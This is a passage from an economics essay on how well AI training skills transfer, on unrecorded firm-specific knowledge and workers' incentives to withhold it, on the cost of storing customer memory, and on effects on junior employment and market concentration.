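Developers keep most of their training tasks secret, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model has transferred a skill or practised it directly. Two people with experience of the market gave Barber and Denain their impressions, but no measurements. A founder said that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. A researcher thought that tasks should build on common skills instead of being unrelated to one another.

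Two of the market reports suggest that transfer is limited. ChinaTalk says that when a model suddenly starts working well in Slack or Google Docs, its developer has trained it for those programs. Kourabi and Patel say the same about improvements in PowerPoint and Excel. If they are right, training on text and code alone was not enough to make a model good at office software. But neither report compares these models with versions that lacked the extra training, and those versions might have improved too.

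Results from 2026 on unfamiliar tasks are mixed. GPT-6 Astra did well at the private games in ARC-AGI-3, although practice on similar ones may have helped. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could apply their programming skill to new research questions, but they showed poor judgement. Judgement may transfer less easily than programming, or the agents may never have learned much of it.

Between March and October 2026, according to OpenAI's internal figures, its agents improved far more at monitoring training runs than at writing code for the systems that serve its models. If skills transferred freely, we might expect more even gains. But writing that code may be harder, and OpenAI also changed things other than the training tasks over those months.

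A developer could measure transfer by training three copies of one model with the same amount of computing power. One copy would practise closing accounts, another would practise many other office skills but no accounting, and the last would receive more general training on text. All three would then close accounts in a program that none had seen. If their success rates were $s_{\text{accounts}}$, $s_{\text{office}}$ and $s_{\text{text}}$, the share of the benefit that transferred would be

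$$T = \frac{s_{\text{office}} - s_{\text{text}}}{s_{\text{accounts}} - s_{\text{text}}}$$

With rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, $T$ would be one half. The developer would repeat the test with the second copy trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 other skills, and with several target skills besides accounting. It would also count how many accounting tasks the second copy then needed to catch up with the first, since that number determines the remaining cost.

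If $T$ rose towards 1 as the range of training grew, and the number of extra tasks fell towards zero, developers could stop paying for each skill separately, and even the fishing cooperatives would get the skills they need almost free. If $T$ levelled off well below 1, each rare skill would still need its own budget, and Patel would be right that teaching skills in advance cannot cover most jobs. We can't tell these outcomes apart from total spending on experts, which could keep rising even if transfer were good, because developers would move on to harder skills as the easier ones became cheap.

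## How unwritten knowledge inside firms affects who can build and use general AI

Even if skills transferred perfectly, a model working for a building-supplies firm would not know that a particular roofing contractor wants a separate invoice for each site. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), an economic model of firms that adopt AI, divides tacit work into two kinds. Some is much the same at every firm, and AI suppliers will learn it over time whatever any one customer does. The rest is specific to one firm, and nobody can learn it from another firm's output.

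Developers have little reason to pay for firm-specific knowledge, because one firm's customs have too few uses to recover the cost. Public text doesn't contain this knowledge. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), the large models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and roughly 99% is in places such as private databases and sites that require a login. Even access to all of that data wouldn't provide knowledge that nobody had recorded.

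Much of what people know at work goes unrecorded for ordinary reasons. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how within organisations, says that employees don't know who could use their knowledge, are too busy to explain it, or have never been asked. A patient AI interviewer could cheaply remove some of these obstacles, but it could do less about people who don't want to share what they know.

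### What workers hold back

In *Labor as Capital* (2025), Cullen, Li and Li model a worker whose employer records her work and trains an AI system on it. The system can hurt her even if it doesn't replace her, because it improves the employer's position when they next negotiate pay.

Suppose the bookkeeper's work is worth $80,000 a year to the firm, and she and the owner evenly split whatever they gain by agreeing. If the firm would get nothing without her and she has no other job to go to, her pay is $40,000. If a system trained on her work could produce $50,000 of that value without her, only $30,000 is left to split, and her pay falls to $15,000. Another employer would limit the fall by paying for her general skill, but not for what she knows about this firm's customers.

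She therefore has a reason to withhold some of that knowledge. In the model, doing so lowers output now and makes the later system worse. Under some conditions, even the firm would have done better to promise not to train on her work.

Cullen and colleagues told workers about such training, and most of them wanted the right to sell their own data. In the model, this right could backfire. If two bookkeepers know the same things, the firm needs only one set of records, so it can play them off against each other until the price is close to zero. Joint ownership prevents this because the firm has to pay both bookkeepers to get any records.

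The best evidence that people do withhold knowledge comes from a later version of the study, summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Half of the 971 participants watched a video explaining that AI can learn from records of what workers do, including their survey answers. Of these, 41% then refused to share their past answers for a $10 bonus, compared with 25% of those whose video left this out. Participants had real money at stake, but survey answers are very different from a bookkeeper's knowledge of her customers.

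Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, studied something closer to real know-how. They had 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources handle a simulated problem from their own line of work. In one, a customer wanted a bigger discount than the participant had authority to give. Participants explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers, and a language model turned all this into a reusable skill. When the skill was for human professionals, 30 of 31 people agreed to share at least some of the material, compared with 23 of 30 when it was for AI systems. The result is statistically significant, but the sample is too small to say how large the difference is.

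Nobody's job depended on the answer in either experiment. If it did, employees might refuse more often, or less often because it is hard to say no to an employer. Most people agreed to share in both studies, so open refusal will probably not stop firms from collecting know-how. Workers who agree but leave out the important part are a bigger problem, because the firm can't tell what is missing.

Workers find it harder to withhold what they know once an AI system is part of the job. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, follow a support worker who replaces the system's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The software logs her correction, and a quality team turns it into a model answer. Engineers then use the two replies as a training pair for the next assistant. She has taught the system by doing her work properly,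 and she could avoid this only by not using it. If she leaves, she loses access to the assistant, but the firm keeps what it learned from her. Her contribution gets harder to trace or remove at each step, and nobody can reliably remove it from the model's weights.

### What firms hold back

A firm must also decide how much of its knowledge to reveal to its AI supplier. In *The Reverse Information Paradox*, published on the site sn scratchpad in July 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that customers give up knowledge as well as money, because they must reveal what they know to make AI useful. Microsoft would benefit if worried firms bought private systems from it, but the concern is reasonable. Business contracts often forbid the supplier to train on a customer's data, but a small firm has no practical way to check whether the supplier complies.

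The risk is greatest when the supplier might become a competitor. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes large AI companies moving into applications, where they compete with software firms that buy their models. *AI value chain*, a blog post from a smaller AI vendor, says that OpenAI has backed a subsidiary with $4 billion, and that the subsidiary's engineers work inside customers' firms and build AI around how those firms operate. These engineers could help a customer write down what its staff know and, in doing so, learn it themselves.

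Secrecy only works if the supplier can't get the knowledge elsewhere. Taitler, Madmon and colleagues (2025), in *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor*, model a publisher that decides what share $\alpha$ of its content to give an AI platform. The platform then decides what share $x$ to buy from outside experts, at a cost of $c$ per unit. The publisher keeps the users whose questions the platform can't answer:

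$$T = (1-\alpha)(1-x)$$

In their example, all the users together are worth 1 to either side, expert content costs 0.32, and the publisher has to pay 0.1 per unit to have its content included. If the publisher shares nothing, the platform buys everything from experts and takes every user. If the publisher shares 68%, buying the rest would cost the platform exactly what it would gain, so it doesn't buy it. The publisher then keeps 32% of the users and pays 0.068 to share its content, which leaves it with 0.252, compared with 0 if it shares nothing.

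The result reverses if no expert can supply the content. With $c$ above 1, the platform would never buy, and a publisher that shared nothing would keep all its users. It would share only if the platform paid more than those users were worth. The model is about articles and videos, but the same reasoning applies to know-how. The building-supplies firm gains nothing by hiding how it closes its accounts, since a supplier can hire any accountant to explain that. It does have good reason to hide which late-paying customers always pay in the end.

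### What it costs to remember one customer

If the firm decides to trust a supplier, the system still has to keep what it learns somewhere. Suppose it has 200,000 tokens of notes on the firm, and the harness puts all of them in the context window for every request. At $4 per million tokens, each call costs

$$\frac{200{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$4 = \$0.80$$

before the model does any work. With 500 calls a day, that is $400 a day, or $100,000 over 250 working days, which is more than most bookkeepers earn.

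Discounts reduce this cost a great deal. Because the notes are the same each time, the supplier can cache the intermediate results of reading them. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the bill falls to $40 a day, plus the cost of storing the notes again whenever they change. Fetching only the 5,000 most relevant tokens would cost $10 a day even without caching, but the search might miss the note about the roofing contractor.

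The alternative is to train a separate set of weights for each customer. The model then no longer has to process the notes, but the supplier can no longer serve many customers at once. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. If 50 customers share one model, a single reading produces a token for each of them, whereas separate weights would require 50 readings.

A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Assume the weights take up 200 gigabytes, the cached notes for one firm take up 10 gigabytes, and an adapter (a small set of added weights) takes up 2 gigabytes. The table shows how much data the chips must read to generate one token for each of 50 firms.

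| What differs between customers | Total read | Read per token |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 200 + 50 × 2 = 300 GB | 6 GB |
| Cached notes | 200 + 50 × 10 = 700 GB | 14 GB |
| All the weights | 50 × 200 = 10,000 GB | 200 GB |

Real systems differ, but separate weights will nearly always be the most expensive choice for a small customer, and the chips running them would also sit idle most of the day. Adapters look cheapest in the table, but it leaves out the cost of training them and the risk that each round of training damages what the last one taught. A separate copy would be much less wasteful for a large bank with enough requests to keep it busy.

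Whether a task is worth doing with full local knowledge therefore depends on cost. A system that replaced several skilled people would pay for itself even at $400 a day. But it makes no sense to spend 80 cents on a call to sort an email if a person could do it for 10 cents.

### Developers who knew their own code

A METR trial published in July 2025 gives some idea of how much missing local knowledge matters. It involved 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. With AI allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

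The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

METR listed unwritten project knowledge as one of five likely causes, which its trial could not separate. The developers knew things about their code that no file recorded, so they had to fix the tools' suggestions even when an outsider would have thought them fine. The other likely causes were too much faith in the tools, the developers' own speed on code they knew well, the size of the projects, and unreliable output.

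*PRAXIS* (2026) describes an agent that had to change a program whose parts relied on a shared rule that nobody had written into the requirements or the code. The agent confidently submitted tidy work that failed every test. Nothing it could see suggested that a rule was missing, so it had no reason to look for one. A new employee wouldn't know the rule either, but would probably soon hear about it from a colleague.

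METR updated its estimates in February 2026, after a second trial with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but called its data weak evidence of how much. Many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI may have helped most on those tasks.

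Between the two trials, nobody wrote down the missing project knowledge. If AI went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up, either that knowledge was never the main problem, or newer models can infer more of it from the code. Models can infer less of this kind of knowledge from a firm's books, because a ledger doesn't show why the firm let a customer pay late.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

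US payroll records suggest that employment of young workers has lagged in the jobs most exposed to AI, even though AI suggestions helped the newest staff most in the call-centre study. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers aged 22 to 25 in those jobs with their peers in less exposed work. AEI's *Learning by Doing* (2025) reports their first estimate, a gap of 13% since 2022. A later version, cited in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), put the gap at 16%, and the August 2026 update put it at 19%. That update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and employment of experienced workers in the same jobs has mostly held steady.

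The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge before tacit knowledge. A graduate brings mainly what she learned from books, and language models are trained on such books. Her older colleague also has knowledge from years of practice that nobody has written down.

This explanation fits, but the payroll data contain no measure of tacit knowledge, and age is a rough substitute. Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology firms were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The researchers compare workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects all its staff equally, but not the effect of a firm's decision to stop recruiting. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) cites another study in which junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell mainly through slower hiring. It is easier not to hire people than to dismiss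 them, so young workers would bear most of a decline whatever caused it.

Older people who have just changed occupation would make a useful comparison. If tacit knowledge protects workers, these newcomers should do nearly as badly as graduates. If firms are simply avoiding dismissals, existing employees of any age should be safe, including young workers who have learned little.

If the gap lasts, it could lead to fewer experts later. Firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can then hire the trained worker. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that junior staff have instead paid for their own training by doing routine work that earns the firm money, such as reviewing contracts. AI can now do much of that work.

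Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when this bargain survives. A simplified version shows the logic. A fully trained worker produces $X$ a year, and the interest rate is $r$. A junior works unpaid for $T$ years but can leave at any time and earn what she is then able to produce. The senior wants her to be as productive as possible, but not so productive that leaving pays better than staying. At time $t$ she should therefore be able to produce

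$$x_t = Xe^{-r(T-t)}$$

The senior keeps this output, which is worth $XTe^{-rT}$ at the start. This value is highest when $T = 1/r$, so at an interest rate of 20% the training lasts five years. The junior begins by producing $X/e$, about 37% of a trained worker's output.

AI disturbs this plan only if it can already do more than that beginner. The central result in *Training in the Age of AI* depends on how much more a trained worker produces than a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than $e$ times as much (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter. If AI could do half of what a trained worker does, the junior would have to start at that level, and the five years would shrink to about three and a half. The senior would have less to teach in exchange for the junior's work, and further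 progress in AI could end the arrangement.

AI can also make experts more productive, which pushes the ratio back up. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that it is "a race between the two".

Automation may reduce the skills passed to the next generation even when it doesn't reduce the number of junior jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices become as skilled as the expert they work for. Suppose an expert with a skill of 10 trains four people. If machines let her manage with two, the other two may find work under an expert with a skill of 6. Everyone still has a job and output rises at first, but the next generation's average skill is 8 instead of 10. Average skill rises if AI saves the best experts so much supervision that they take on more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the first case better, but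 says there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go.

A shortage of experts would also affect AI, since developers rely on them for training exercises and firms need them to notice a system's mistakes. A machine that learned well on the job could fill some of the gap if it learned from today's experts before they retired.

### Who can pay

Teaching a model thousands of common skills takes a large investment before the first sale, which favours the biggest laboratories. Distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, reduces that advantage. A follower could send a leading model 20,000 accounting problems and train its own model on the answers that pass a check. If each answer ran to 10,000 tokens at $15 per million, the answers would cost $3,000, compared with the earlier estimate of about $2 million for teaching the same skill from scratch. The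 follower would still need to write the problems and pay for training. Laboratories try to prevent distillation by banning it in their terms and hiding the model's reasoning.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were roughly four months behind the best closed ones. Distillation may be one reason the lag is so short. If a rival can offer the same accounting skill for almost nothing after four months, a developer that keeps $10 per closing needs 50,000 closings a month to recover its $2 million before then. Only very common skills sell that fast. Cheap copying therefore makes widely used skills available to almost everyone, but it gives developers even less reason to teach rare ones, and followers can't copy skills that nobody has taught.

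Distillation also can't copy what a system has learned about one firm if that knowledge stays in the firm's private notes or adapter. A small firm could run an open model on its own machines and share nothing with a supplier. The model would be about four months behind the best ones, which may hardly matter in bookkeeping. But with no other customers' requests to batch with its own, the firm would pay for chips that sat idle between requests. Keeping the work private costs less per request for firms with enough work to keep the chips busy.

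Large firms have another advantage if AI can record local know-how. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) compare a café chain that owns all its shops with one whose local managers own them. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps some of the benefit if she falls out with the chain. As long as only she can hold that knowledge, it is better for her to own the café.

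Once AI lets headquarters hold the knowledge too, central ownership is certain to do better in the model if

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

Here $\lambda$ is the value of a manager's effort when headquarters coordinates the shops, divided by its value without coordination, and $\alpha$ is the share of the value without coordination that she could realise alone. If she could realise a tenth, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 30%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries as a result. That prediction depends on managers still making the effort to learn things that headquarters can then take from them, which is the same problem as in the bookkeeper's case.

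### What slows firms down in 2026

Most firms don't yet use AI enough for missing local knowledge to hold them back. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI, measured by the same US Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Nearly four firms in five therefore don't use AI at all, even though a model can draft an advertisement or explain a tax form without knowing anything about the firm. Something more basic must be stopping many of them, such as cost, distrust or not seeing a use for it.

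Local knowledge is a more plausible obstacle for large firms that have already started using AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This could be because agents don't know how a company works, but it could also be because reorganisation is slow, or because the savings are too small or too recent to show up in the accounts.

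A company could test whether missing knowledge slows the adoption of AI agents by comparing similar jobs in different departments. Some departments have written nearly everything down, while others rely on what a few people remember. If agents spread quickly in the well-documented departments and stalled in the others, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If they stalled in both kinds of department, giving agents better memory would not be enough to get them used.
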